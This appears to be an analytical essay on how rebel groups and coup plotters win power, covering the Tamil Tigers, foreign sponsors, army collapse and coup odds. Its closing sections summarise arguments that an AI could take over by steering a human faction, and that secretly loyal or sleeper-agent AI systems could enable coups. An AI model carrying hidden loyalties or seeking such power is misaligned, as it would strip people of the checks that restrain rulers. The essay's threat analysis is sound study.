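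The political scientists Luis de la Calle and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca think that whether a group holds territory explains much of the difference between terrorists and guerrillas. In their account, a group without territory has to stay small and secret, which limits it to bombings and assassinations. A group with territory can fight openly, at least near home, and rely more on ambushes and assaults. They found that armed groups' choice of tactics broadly follows this pattern. This fits Merari's view that groups rely on terrorism alone when they are too weak for anything else. Groups that gain territory may still plant bombs outside it, as Hezbollah did.

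An armed group that holds land is easier for its enemy to find. Hiding is a great advantage. Kalyvas cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas. A group gives up the advantage of hiding when it runs a court or a training camp, because these have to stay in one place for people to use them.

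An armed group that holds territory also has to defend the people who live there. Guerrillas who leave a valley when the army arrives lose little equipment, but the villagers who worked with them stay behind. A Greek Communist remembered protesting after a guerrilla had a neighbour tried and beaten: "You are leaving but we have to stay here." Once the army has come, villagers will make more excuses the next time the guerrillas ask for help.

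RAND found that governments won only when they were strong enough, by the decisive phase, to force the rebels to fight as guerrillas. Rebels who can hold ground against an army are therefore in a strong position, but trying to hold it without enough strength gives the army the conventional battle it prefers.

### Why do rebels build courts and schools?

Administration lets a rebel group control villages with fewer guards. No group has enough guards to watch every path and stop villagers from helping the police, but a village committee knows who has visited the district town and who has quarrelled with whom. Its members supply this information and in return get the power to run their own village. Kalyvas found such committees in wars from revolutionary France to the Philippines. Courts also give the group information, because people with disputes come in and explain their affairs.

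Some people also benefit from rebel rule and so want it to last. The Vietnamese Communists redistributed land, including fields that richer peasants had left when they fled the fighting. A poor family given one of these fields could lose it if the government returned. But a long war reduces the benefits that helped the rebels establish themselves. The fighting made the fields dangerous to farm, and in time most villagers cared more about survival than land. The Communists recruited mainly by persuasion between 1957 and 1962, but later relied increasingly on conscription.

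Many armed groups hold land and provide almost nothing. The political scientist Ana Arjona, who studied communities in Colombia's war, thinks whether a group provides more depends first on how long it expects to stay. Fighters who expect to leave soon, or who don't obey their commanders, tend to loot. A group that plans to stay wants order, since people who know the rules are easier to tax and watch.

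How much an armed group governs depends partly on the residents. In Colombia, communities that already had a trusted way of settling disputes could resist together, and the armed group often limited itself to security and taxes. The group could take over much more of daily life where the existing courts were corrupt or absent. Control therefore does not always produce obedience, since some communities could bargain with an armed group even though it had all the guns.

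Megan Stewart, another political scientist, gives more weight to rebels' goals. She found that groups fighting for a state of their own were more likely than others to open services such as schools and clinics to everyone in their territory, including people who gave them nothing. A group that used these services only to gain recruits would have reason to reserve them for its supporters. Stewart argues that groups seeking independence want both the people they govern and foreign governments to see them as a state. In later work she shows that some revolutionary movements copied the Chinese Communists' methods of government even when this lost them support, because they were fighting to change society.

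Zachariah Mampilly, who compared rebel governments in Sri Lanka, Sudan and Congo, argues that people judge rebels against what the old state provided. Villagers who never had health care may be content with rebels who only run courts. Sri Lankans were used to free schools and hospitals, so rebels there had to keep them open or explain why they had closed.

### The Tamil Tigers' state

The Tamil Tigers built a more complete state than almost any other rebel group of their time. They emerged in the 1970s from the Tamil minority's resentment of Sri Lankan governments dominated by the Sinhalese majority. In July 1983 they killed 13 soldiers in an ambush, and Sinhalese mobs then killed hundreds of Tamils in riots. About 125,000 Tamils moved from the south to the north, and thousands more went abroad. The riots gave the Tigers far more recruits and donors than the ambush alone could have.

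The Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, relied on force as well as popularity. The Tigers killed or absorbed the members of rival Tamil groups until they had hardly any competition. A Tamil who wanted self-rule but disliked Prabhakaran then had no other armed group to join. The Tigers also expelled some 70,000 Muslims from the north in October 1990.

After an Indian peacekeeping force left in March 1990, the Tigers took over much of the north and east. The army recaptured the city of Jaffna in 1995, so the Tigers moved their government south to the forests and farms of the Vanni, and later centred it in the town of Kilinochchi. They had their own legal code, judges, police force and bank. Their officials taxed shops and farms, and collected duties on goods that came up the main road. The Sri Lankan government kept paying teachers and doctors in Tiger areas, partly because it still claimed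 the residents as its citizens. The Tigers supervised these services and avoided much of the expense.

Holding land let the Tamil Tigers build forces that an underground group could not. In July 1996 they overran the army base at Mullaitivu, killed about 1,200 soldiers and carried off artillery, mortars and rocket launchers. In April 2000 they took Elephant Pass, which controls the way into the Jaffna peninsula. They had a navy, the Sea Tigers, and later a few light aircraft, which bombed an air base near the capital, Colombo, in March 2007. According to RAND, this was the first air raid by insurgents without a foreign government's help.

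Throughout these years the Tigers also killed civilians in places they did not control. Their suicide bombers attacked the central bank in Colombo in 1996, killing about 90 people, and they bombed a commuter train that July. Most of the victims were Sinhalese, so such attacks lost the Tigers little support among the Tamils they taxed. But many Indians, including some who had once helped the Tigers, turned against them after a bomber killed the former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi in 1991.

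### How the Tigers lost everything

The Tigers' decline began in March 2004, when their eastern commander, known as Colonel Karuna, broke with Prabhakaran. Karuna complained that easterners did much of the fighting while northerners held nearly all the senior posts. The Tigers' government had looked united to outsiders, but the split lost it the loyalty of the fighters from half its territory.

RAND puts Karuna's force at 500 to 600 men, while other accounts give him several thousand. Both may be roughly right, because most of his fighters went home after the northern Tigers attacked them. Those who stayed told the army what they knew about the eastern camps and paths, and the army cleared the east by mid-2007. In Kalyvas's terms, informing had become much safer because easterners who talked now had local gunmen to protect them.

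When the Tigers lost the east, they also lost recruits and taxes, and they demanded more from the people they still controlled. They had long conscripted one member of each family, including children. As casualties rose, they took a second or third. Parents hid their children or married them off early to keep them out of the war. The Tigers still controlled the Vanni, but each round of conscription reduced the cooperation that their courts and police had taken years to build.

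Meanwhile, the government had rebuilt its forces. It bought better weapons, recruited heavily and sank the ships that brought the Tigers' arms, while foreign police made it harder for the Tigers to raise money abroad. The Tigers were now fighting a larger army, mostly as a regular army themselves, with trenches and artillery. They had scattered into the forest when Indian troops took Jaffna in 1987, but they chose to defend Kilinochchi because abandoning it would have meant giving up their claim to be a state.

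After Kilinochchi fell in January 2009, the Tigers retreated towards the coast, took some 300,000 civilians with them and shot people who tried to leave. The army shelled the shrinking area, including places it had told civilians were safe. A United Nations panel later found it credible that up to 40,000 civilians had died in the final months, most of them from government shelling. Soldiers killed Prabhakaran on 18 May.

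The government won, even though indiscriminate violence of this kind should drive people to the rebels. The Tigers could no longer protect anyone who turned to them, and civilians who escaped crossed to the army that was shelling them. Many Tamils still wanted self-rule but could no longer supply a group fighting for it. The government put nearly all the survivors into guarded camps and looked for Tigers among them. No Tamil armed group has held territory in Sri Lanka since.

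## How much depends on outside sponsors and on a weak government?

When the Sri Lankan army closed in on the Tamil Tigers in 2009, no foreign government rescued them. India had trained and armed them in the 1980s, but in 1987 it sent troops to disarm the Tamil groups and ended up fighting the Tigers. A state sponsor can give rebels things that villagers cannot, such as artillery or refuge across a border, but it can also withdraw them.

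### Eighty-nine wars compared

RAND's *How Insurgencies End* compares groups that had sponsors with groups that did not. It starts with a list of 127 conflicts by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin. Each conflict had killed at least 1,000 people, including at least 100 on each side. Connable and Libicki removed 51 that looked more like countercoups or brief uprisings and added 13, mostly wars that passed 1,000 deaths after the original list ended in 1999.

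In 2006, RAND analysts answered two sets of questions about each war, including whether a foreign state had supported the rebels and whether that support had ended. Most of the analysts already knew the region or the war. They also knew who had won, which may have influenced their answers to questions that required judgement, such as how competent the rebels were.

The 1,000-death minimum leaves out groups that the police broke up early. Some wars were also hard to classify. The analysts treated whoever held Kabul as the Afghan government, and Lebanon's government hardly took part in the country's civil war. Because the answers date from 2006, the Taliban's second war and the Tigers' war both count as unfinished. Some of the study's tables add up to slightly more or fewer than 89 wars, so a difference of one or two cases means little.

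The results for sponsorship are as follows.

| Rebels' outside help | Rebels won | Government won | Mixed result | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State sponsor that stayed | 19 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| State sponsor that withdrew | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Only non-state helpers, such as emigrants | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1 | 12 | 4 | 5 |

Groups with a state sponsor won 21 wars and lost 11, or about two wins for each defeat. Groups whose sponsor withdrew completely won one war for every four they lost. A gap as large as the one between the first two rows would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. RAND calls the effect of withdrawal one of its most robust findings, but warns that its findings are correlations and may not show causes.

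Sanctuary abroad made a similar difference if the host was willing. Groups with a willing host won 20 wars and lost 12, while those with no sanctuary won three and lost 13. Groups that hid in a country that did not want them but could not keep them out won three and lost three, too few decided wars to prove much. RAND suggests that a willing host matters partly because it usually provides other help. Of the 14 groups with unwilling hosts, five had no outside support and three had very little.

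Losing a refuge can stop a rebellion without settling the dispute behind it. Malay Muslim rebels in southern Thailand used to shelter across the border in Malaysia. After Malaysia agreed to keep them out, their supplies shrank, and within a few years the main groups had stopped fighting. But the Thai government did little about the south's poverty and resentment, and a new generation took up arms around 2001.

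### What do sponsors want in return?

An earlier RAND review rated foreign states as significant suppliers of money, refuge, diplomatic backing, arms, training and direct military support, and found that emigrant communities mattered mainly for money. Few private donors could match what a large state can send. Between 1964 and 1975, China gave North Vietnam about 1.9 million small arms, more than 64,000 artillery pieces and mortars, and 560 tanks. North Vietnam was itself sponsoring the Vietcong guerrillas in the south.

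Sponsors have their own aims, which can differ from the rebels'. In 1996 Rwanda wanted to break up refugee camps in eastern Zaire, from which men responsible for the 1994 genocide were raiding Rwanda. With Uganda's help, it united several small Zairean rebel groups in an alliance. Laurent Kabila, a veteran rebel with few fighters of his own, became its leader. Rwandan officers ran much of the campaign, which took the capital, Kinshasa, in seven months. A Rwandan officer then served as chief of staff of the new government's army. Many Congolese resented this, and in July 1998 Kabila ordered the Rwandan troops to leave. Within days Rwanda was backing a new rebellion against him, and his government survived only because Angola and Zimbabwe sent troops.

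Sponsors may also support rival groups. India armed several Tamil groups at once, which gave it influence over all of them, but their men later killed one another. In Angola, three movements fought the Portuguese and then each other. One of them, UNITA, received help from at least a dozen governments over the years, but none fully committed to it. China trained UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, and 11 of his men, and sent a few weapons. Egypt then became UNITA's main supplier but sent too little. By 1970 UNITA was responsible for less than 5 per cent of the attacks on Portuguese forces.

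Portugal left Angola in 1975, and South Africa invaded to support UNITA and an allied movement. The Soviet Union sent tanks, rockets and aircraft to their rival, the MPLA, and Cuba sent thousands of soldiers. South Africa withdrew, and the MPLA has governed Angola ever since. UNITA fought on until government troops killed its leader, Jonas Savimbi, in 2002. RAND concludes that the MPLA benefited more from a few steady sponsors than UNITA did from a dozen unreliable ones.

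A sponsor can withdraw its support for reasons unrelated to the rebels' cause. The Greek Communists who fought their government in the late 1940s depended on Yugoslavia for weapons, training and refuge. When the army attacked, the rebels crossed the border, regrouped and came back. In 1948 Yugoslavia's leader, Marshal Tito, broke with the Soviet Union, and the Greek party sided with the Soviets. Tito closed the border in July 1949, and the rebels had lost the war by the end of the year.

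The Iraqi Kurds lost their sponsor even more suddenly in March 1975, when the shah of Iran stopped supporting their rebellion in return for a border settlement with Iraq. The rebellion collapsed within weeks.

### Do sponsors create winners or pick them?

Coming defeat may cause sponsors to withdraw, since a sponsor that expects its clients to lose has good reason to stop supporting them. RAND's figures on withdrawal therefore don't prove that sponsors decide wars. Sponsors may also choose promising groups to begin with. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Idean Salehyan, Kristian Gleditsch and David Cunningham found that moderately strong rebels were the most likely to have foreign support. Very weak groups have little to offer a sponsor, and very strong ones have less reason to accept its conditions.

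The best evidence that sponsors matter comes from cases where the sponsor withdrew for its own reasons. The shah abandoned the Kurds because Iraq offered him something he wanted more, although the Iraqi army was already pushing them back. Greece provides weaker evidence. By the time Tito closed the border, the Greek army had American aid, an aggressive new commander and nearly 200,000 men to fight about 20,000 rebels. The rebels had also given up hit-and-run attacks to hold mountain positions. They would probably have lost even if the border had stayed open, though more slowly.

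Newer data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program record which rebels and governments received foreign weapons, money, training, refuge or troops each year. *How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)* (Aronson, Huth and colleagues, 2015) combines these records with its own estimates of rebel strength. Rebels with foreign weapons, supplies or money were less likely to be defeated in a given year than groups of similar size that were equally secure at home. The paper mentions no similar effect on rebels' chances of success. However, foreign money may be what allowed some groups to recruit large armies in the first place, and comparing groups of similar size hides that benefit.

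Sponsors probably back groups that were already likely to win more often than they make a group win. Kabila's victory was unusual because Rwanda sent its own soldiers to win it. More often, a sponsor keeps a moderately strong group alive for years, as Pakistan did with the Taliban, and whether the group wins depends largely on what happens to the government it is fighting.

### Large armies or political programmes?

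Many officers and scholars think that the way each side treats civilians largely decides these wars, because villagers can hide a small rebel group or inform on it. On this view, a government wins by offering people security, services and reforms.

Aronson and colleagues think this view underrates ordinary military strength. They studied 247 rebel groups between 1975 and 2014. For each year, they estimated how many armed fighters a group had and rated its shelter inside the country as absent, contested or secure. They counted a group as successful if it overthrew the government, won concessions or was left in control of territory.

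They then calculated the yearly odds of each outcome for four typical kinds of group. The last column below extends their figures to show how often each kind would eventually succeed if those odds never changed. For example, of every 100 small groups with secure shelter, 31 would stop fighting in a given year, and three of those 31 (about 10 per cent) would have succeeded.

| Group | Succeeds | Fights on | Draw | Loses | Eventual success |
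|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, struggling to find shelter | 6% | 17% | 26% | 52% | 7% |
| Small, mostly secure shelter | 3% | 69% | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| Medium, mostly contested shelter | 8% | 64% | 13% | 15% | 22% |
| Strong, mostly secure shelter | 15% | 76% | 5% | 4% | 63% |

Good shelter lets a small group keep fighting much longer but hardly improves its chances of success. To do well, a group also needs a large force. Aronson and colleagues found much the same when they looked only at guerrilla wars, where numbers should matter least according to the older view.

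Governments that killed more civilians were no more or less likely to defeat the rebels, but rebels were more likely to succeed against them. Aronson and colleagues suspect that this is because governments kill more when they are already in trouble, though it could also mean that repression backfires. Killings by rebels made little difference except to reduce the chance of a draw.

RAND found a clearer pattern when it looked at whom rebels attacked. Groups that used broad, indiscriminate terror won five wars and lost 11. Groups that used what RAND calls selective terror, almost always against members of the government, won 14 and lost eight. A gap this large between the two would occur by chance about one time in ten. On the narrow definition, most of this selective violence is guerrilla warfare. Groups that used little or no terror won four wars and lost four, so there is no sign that selective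 killing is necessary to win.

Aronson and colleagues do not fully refute the older view, because they measured the treatment of civilians only by counting killings. They did not measure land reform, honest courts or fair elections, so their results cannot show whether such programmes work. A group may also have many fighters because its programme is popular, or because recruits join the side that already seems to be winning. The study gives good evidence that rebels need an army, but much less evidence about how they raise one.

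RAND's ratings seem to contradict even that. The rebels it rated as least competent won four wars and lost four, while the most competent won four and lost six. But RAND gave each group a single rating for the whole war, whereas Aronson and colleagues counted fighters every year. Many of the least competent groups also fought very weak governments, in countries such as Sierra Leone and Tajikistan. A few thousand poorly trained men may be able to win if the army they face is no better.

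### How foreign help and fear of coups weaken armies

Governments receive foreign help too, but in RAND's data they do no better with it. Those with foreign troops or air support won four wars, lost five, and had mixed results in eight. Those that received only indirect help, such as money or advisers, won two and lost four, while those with no significant help won 22 and lost 17. Governments usually ask for foreign troops when they are in trouble, so these figures do not prove that help is harmful.

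Sustaining a rebellion can take far fewer resources than suppressing it. In the 1960s, Egypt sent at least 40,000 soldiers to defend a new republican government in North Yemen against supporters of the king it had deposed. Saudi Arabia gave the royalists money and diplomatic support, which was enough to hold the Egyptians to a stalemate. Egypt lost more than 25,000 men, and the war ended in a deal that gave the royalists a share of power.

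A government can also lose the foreign help it depends on. South Vietnam's army had learned to fight with American aircraft, artillery and supplies. After the last American combat troops left, the United States halved its aid between 1973 and 1974. By late 1974 a fifth of South Vietnam's air force could not fly for lack of fuel and parts, and infantrymen had a ration of 85 bullets a day. North Vietnam's regular army took Saigon in April 1975. RAND doubts that the government would have lasted more than a few years even with continued aid, but it might not have fallen so fast.

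Losing a sponsor's money can matter more than losing its troops. Najibullah's government in Afghanistan survived the Soviet army's withdrawal because Soviet aid kept coming. After the aid ended at the start of 1992, Abdul Rashid Dostum, a northern militia leader whose men had depended on it, changed sides, and the government fell within months.

Colombia shows that outside help can work when the government does its own fighting. From 2000 the United States gave it at least $4.9 billion in military support, and its army and police grew from 279,000 to 415,000 people. According to Colombian government figures, the FARC shrank from 17,000 members in 2001 to 8,000 in 2007.

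Some rulers weaken their armies on purpose. Mobutu Sese Seko, the president Kabila overthrew in Zaire, had taken power in a coup, so he had reason to fear his own officers. He looked after a presidential guard recruited largely from his home region and left most of the army to live by extortion. Unpaid soldiers looted Kinshasa in 1991 and 1993. When Kabila's forces approached, many soldiers robbed the towns they were supposed to defend and then fled. Dividing an army may protect a ruler from a coup, but it leaves few units willing or able to stop a rebellion.

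The kind of government also seems to matter. In RAND's data, pseudo-democracies, which hold elections but lack free voting and the rule of law, won one war and lost six. Democracies won nine and lost none, though ten of their wars were unfinished, and dictatorships won 19 and lost 14. Connable and Libicki think pseudo-democracies are too unfair to win people over but can't be as brutal as dictatorships without giving up the appearance of democracy. However, RAND notes that Sri Lanka became less democratic in response to the Tigers, so some governments may have been pseudo-democracies because they already faced a dangerous rebellion.

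### Why do governments fall suddenly?

An army can decay for years and then collapse in days, as the armies in Mosul, Afghanistan and Syria did. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model helps explain this. His main example was a riot, which each person joins once enough others have joined. The same reasoning applies to soldiers, who each surrender once enough others have.

Suppose an army has 100 commanders. Each has a threshold, which is the number of other commanders who have to surrender before he will. The first commander's threshold is 0, the second's is 1, the third's is 2, and so on up to 99. The first surrenders without waiting for anyone. The second surrenders because one commander has, the third because two have, and so on until all 100 have surrendered.

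If the second commander's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first commander still surrenders. But nobody else is willing to surrender after seeing only one commander do so, so the other 99 fight on.

Surrenders continue as long as more commanders are willing to surrender than have already done so. Let F(n) be the number of commanders with a threshold of n or less. After n surrenders, another follows if F(n) is greater than n, and surrenders stop if the two are equal. In the first army, F(n) is n + 1 until everyone has surrendered. In the second army, F(1) is 1, so surrenders stop after the first.

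Small events can therefore have very large effects.

| Army | Commanders lost |
|---|---|
| Thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on to 99 | 100 |
| Second commander's threshold raised to 2 | 1 |
| Second army, but rebels also overrun one other post | 100 |
| Second army, but bad news lowers every threshold by 1 | 100 |

In the third case, the overrun post is the second loss, and two losses are enough to persuade the next commanders to give up. The fourth case resembles the loss of a foreign patron, because every commander hears the news at about the same time and has less reason to hold out.

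These armies would be almost impossible to tell apart beforehand, because the average threshold is 49.50 in the first and 49.51 in the second. Commanders also have good reason to hide their thresholds, since admitting a willingness to surrender could get them shot, and some may not know what they would do until they have to decide. Even an excellent intelligence service could therefore fail to predict when an army will collapse. Afterwards, people will probably look for a large cause, even though one man's decision made the difference.

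But collapse depends on more than luck. If ten of 100 commanders had thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and the other 90 would wait for at least 50 surrenders, exactly ten would surrender. An army like that can withstand a good deal of bad news. Analysts can't measure thresholds directly, but they can find out whether soldiers get paid and fed, whether help reaches besieged posts, and whether the rebels spare those who surrender. From this they may be able to tell that an army is fragile, but not when it will collapse.

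RAND recommends watching for desertions and defections, especially by senior officers, and for a drop in the number of civilians who give the government information. The threshold model gives some reason for caution about these signs. In the second army, one commander defects and no others follow. The first army has no defections until its first commander gives up, and by then it may be too late to act, so a month without defections is weak evidence that an army is sound.

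In real armies, unlike in the model, commanders pay most attention to neighbouring posts, and their thresholds for surrender change as the war goes on. A government with a mobile reserve can sometimes stop a run of surrenders by publicly rescuing one garrison, which gives the others a reason to wait.

The model also helps explain why rebels usually decline more slowly than governments. A rebel group that loses nine-tenths of its members can hide the rest, who are often the least willing to give up, whereas a government that has lost that share of its garrisons has usually lost its capital too. Rebels facing a fragile army may therefore gain more by persuading two or three commanders to surrender than by winning several battles.

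## Can a small group seize power without mass support or territory?

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he ruled the Aztec capital. Military officers have taken over countries overnight in coups. Neither Cortés nor these officers spent years winning over villages or building courts, as the FLN and the Taliban did. They either succeeded without popular support and territory or relied on support and territory that belonged to others.

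### Three conquests by small forces

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that small forces have sometimes conquered large regions with only modest advantages, and that an AI might do the same. Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster and says he is not a historian.

Cortés marched inland, fighting some peoples and allying with others, and took the Aztec emperor hostage in Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants drove him out with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and took the city.

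Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war was ending. He ambushed the emperor, Atahualpa, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. Some Inca generals helped him take the capital, Cuzco, and he then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

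Kokotajlo doubts that weapons explain these victories. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the missing factor is cunning, which came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century. Their opponents had never dealt with such people and often misjudged them. The invaders also knew little about the places they attacked, and they fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him.

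Kokotajlo infers from this that an AI would not need miraculous weapons to take over. It might advise one human faction, help it win, and end up as the real ruler.

Kokotajlo reasonably answers the objection that he merely picked three lucky conquerors from history. He found Albuquerque only after predicting from the other two that there would be a third case from the same period. His claim that such men seldom failed is less convincing. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

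### Whose army took Tenochtitlan?

About 99 of every 100 attackers at Tenochtitlan were local people, by Kokotajlo's own figures. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent histories and calls it a "misleading question" to ask how a few Spaniards beat vast empires. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians reviewed, treats the city's fall as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. In this account, the Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards because they found the Spaniards useful against the Aztecs. Matthew Restall, another of the historians, now regrets using the term "native allies" because local leaders often started the alliances.

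These historians show that the Spanish had mass support, but not why the smallest partner gained power over the others. The Spanish later broke their treaties with the peoples who had fought beside them and ruled them too. Kokotajlo would credit Spanish cunning. Another possible explanation is that new Spaniards kept arriving while epidemics kept killing the local population, which shifted the balance of power between the partners every year.

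Several readers of the essay, including Matthew Barnett, thought disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo added the caveat that such conquests may need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a comment, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he had predicted that he would come to put Cortés's chance of winning without disease above 10 per cent. This is a much weaker claim than saying that modest advantages were enough.

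The timing of the smallpox epidemic in Mexico supports both sides. Cortés took the emperor hostage before smallpox reached the capital, so disease does not explain his first success. But he was then expelled, and he took the city for good only after smallpox had killed many people on all sides. An epidemic had also weakened the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived. Albuquerque had no such help, but he took ports that his ships could supply and did not try to rule the empires behind them. None of the three men conquered a large, healthy and united population.

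The historians in Dyck's review would not agree with Barnett either. They play down disease and technology and describe opponents who learned quickly. Alan Covey gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

The Spanish also gained real control slowly. Restall argues that the conquest remained incomplete throughout the sixteenth century. Manco Inca escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the Spanish did not end Inca resistance until 1572. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. But a people can lose its chance to expel an invader long before the invader controls the whole territory. Manco's forces failed to retake Cuzco, and no later Inca ruler came as close.

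The conquests are therefore good evidence that a few outsiders can take charge of a much larger coalition, but hardly any evidence that they can win without one.

### Taking over a state that already works

Coup plotters have to remove the ruler and get everyone else to accept their orders. They do not have to build an army, a tax office or a police force, because the government they overthrow already has them. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to unseat the sitting executive. This definition excludes foreign invasions and rebel armies that storm the capital, so the League could not stage a coup unless a general joined it.

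Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists, checked the doubtful cases against news reports, and found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries. Of these, 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes* reports almost the same rate from a later version of the data, with 245 successes in 491 attempts. Both rates are far higher than the share of Fortna's rebel groups that won outright.

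A success rate of one in two makes coups look easier than they are. Powell and Thyne left out plots that the police uncovered before anyone acted, because governments often invent such plots. Officers who expect to fail also usually don't try. A coup counts as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, so the successes could include a junta that fell on the eighth. The odds also don't apply equally everywhere. More than two-thirds of the attempts took place in Africa and the Americas, and only 12 in Europe.

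The plotters' position matters a great deal. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) sorts 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 by whether the leaders already belonged to the political elite, as defence ministers, service chiefs and junta members do. It counts a coup as successful only if the plotters held power for ten days. The following figures are calculated from the paper's totals and percentages.

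| Leaders of the attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Other officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |

A coup led by a service chief may have only a dozen plotters, but from the start they can use a chain of command that thousands of people already obey.

### Why most of the army can stay in barracks

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, including some in Ghana, where he interviewed officers from both sides. In a coup, each officer tries to join the side he thinks the others will join. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises Singh's conclusion that a coup is not decided by strength, as a battle is, or by popularity, as an election is. Singh calls the plotters' main task "making a fact", which Australian Outlook explains as bluffing senior officers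 into believing that most of the army has already joined the plotters.

The threshold model of surrender uses much the same reasoning, but an officer in a coup can also wait. Suppose a colonel expects to lose 10 if he backs the losing side, nothing if he backs the winner, and 2 if he keeps his men in barracks, whoever wins. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, his expected losses are 10 × (1 − p) for joining it, 10 × p for resisting it and 2 for waiting.

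| Chance he gives the coup | Loss if he joins | Loss if he resists | Loss if he waits | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1 | 2 | Resist |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 2 | Wait |
| 90% | 1 | 9 | 2 | Join |

The colonel waits if he thinks the plotters have between a 20 and 80 per cent chance of winning. To keep him from opposing them, they therefore only need to convince him that they might win. If most colonels reason this way, the few units that act decide the outcome, and the army's total size matters little.

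The colonel's loyalties can change the result. If he would feel ashamed to abandon the president, and this shame makes joining the coup and waiting each worth 4 less to him, he resists as long as he gives the coup less than a 60 per cent chance of success. An army full of such colonels is much harder to bluff, which may be one reason coups are rare in established democracies.

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, thinks Singh pays too little attention to this kind of loyalty. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data start in 1950. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some senior generals were ready to support them. But the emperor ordered the army to suppress the uprising. Few Japanese officers could defy a ruler they considered divine, and the coup collapsed within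 days.

Singh's theory fits the Soviet coup of August 1991 better. The plotters had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side spread word that soldiers were deserting in large numbers, and the plotters lost confidence and called off their attack on the parliament.

Civilians can also decide the outcome, although Singh thinks they rarely do. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station and announced that they had taken over. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan addressed the nation by mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. In March 1920, troops marched into Berlin to install Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, and army commanders refused to fight them. Kapp held the capital, but officials would not carry out his orders, workers went on strike across the country, and he gave up after four days.

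### If nobody has to agree

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the check that stopped Kapp. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems did their jobs, one person or a very small group might seize a state without persuading anybody. The paper's main concern is coups by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies that build the best AI.

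The paper describes three risk factors, one of which is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders.

A small group could also seize power through AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person. The head of a company might have its AI systems build the next generation to serve him or her in secret, and each generation could pass that loyalty on until an army bought the systems. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models trained to hide a goal until they can act on it. A 2025 paper described such deception as basic and easy to discover, but predicted that it would become much harder to detect.

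The last is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could then threaten a government even if its army had not replaced any soldiers. According to the paper, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so a fraction of an army might be enough.

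The paper describes what could happen, using invented scenarios, and assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in these fields. The open and secret loyalties also matter only if armies and governments hand over a great deal of work to AI. The paper acknowledges both points and adds that a small group would still find it hard to take over if everyone had equally good AI, since rivals could keep one another in check.

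The danger of a coup depends less on whether AI systems replace soldiers than on whom those systems obey. A colonel deciding whether to join a coup weighs his career, his conscience and his guess about what other colonels will do. An AI system trained to obey the plotters would join them whatever their chances. If an army bought all its systems from one supplier, a hundred units might all make the same choice. That uniformity could also protect a government, because a hundred units that all refused illegal orders, whoever seemed to be winning, would be a stronger barrier than a hundred nervous colonels.

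A mutiny in Niger suggests that troops who don't share the army's loyalties can make a large difference. In August 2026, soldiers angry about jihadist attacks seized part of the air base at the capital's airport. According to *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026), the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard sent to retake it, and it was unclear who was in control until Russia's Africa Corps intervened. The Russians had only 200 to 300 people in the country. The analyst Wassim Nasr said that repression is easier "when it's a foreign force". The Russians saved a government, but similar troops could also help overthrow one. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added the episode to their list of coup attempts.

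Seizing a capital would still be easier than running the country afterwards. To survive a strike like the one in 1920, plotters would need AI that could keep the ministries, ports and power stations working. A country might automate much of its army long before AI could do this. A coup in such a country could succeed at first but collapse within a week, unless the plotters could frighten people back to work.

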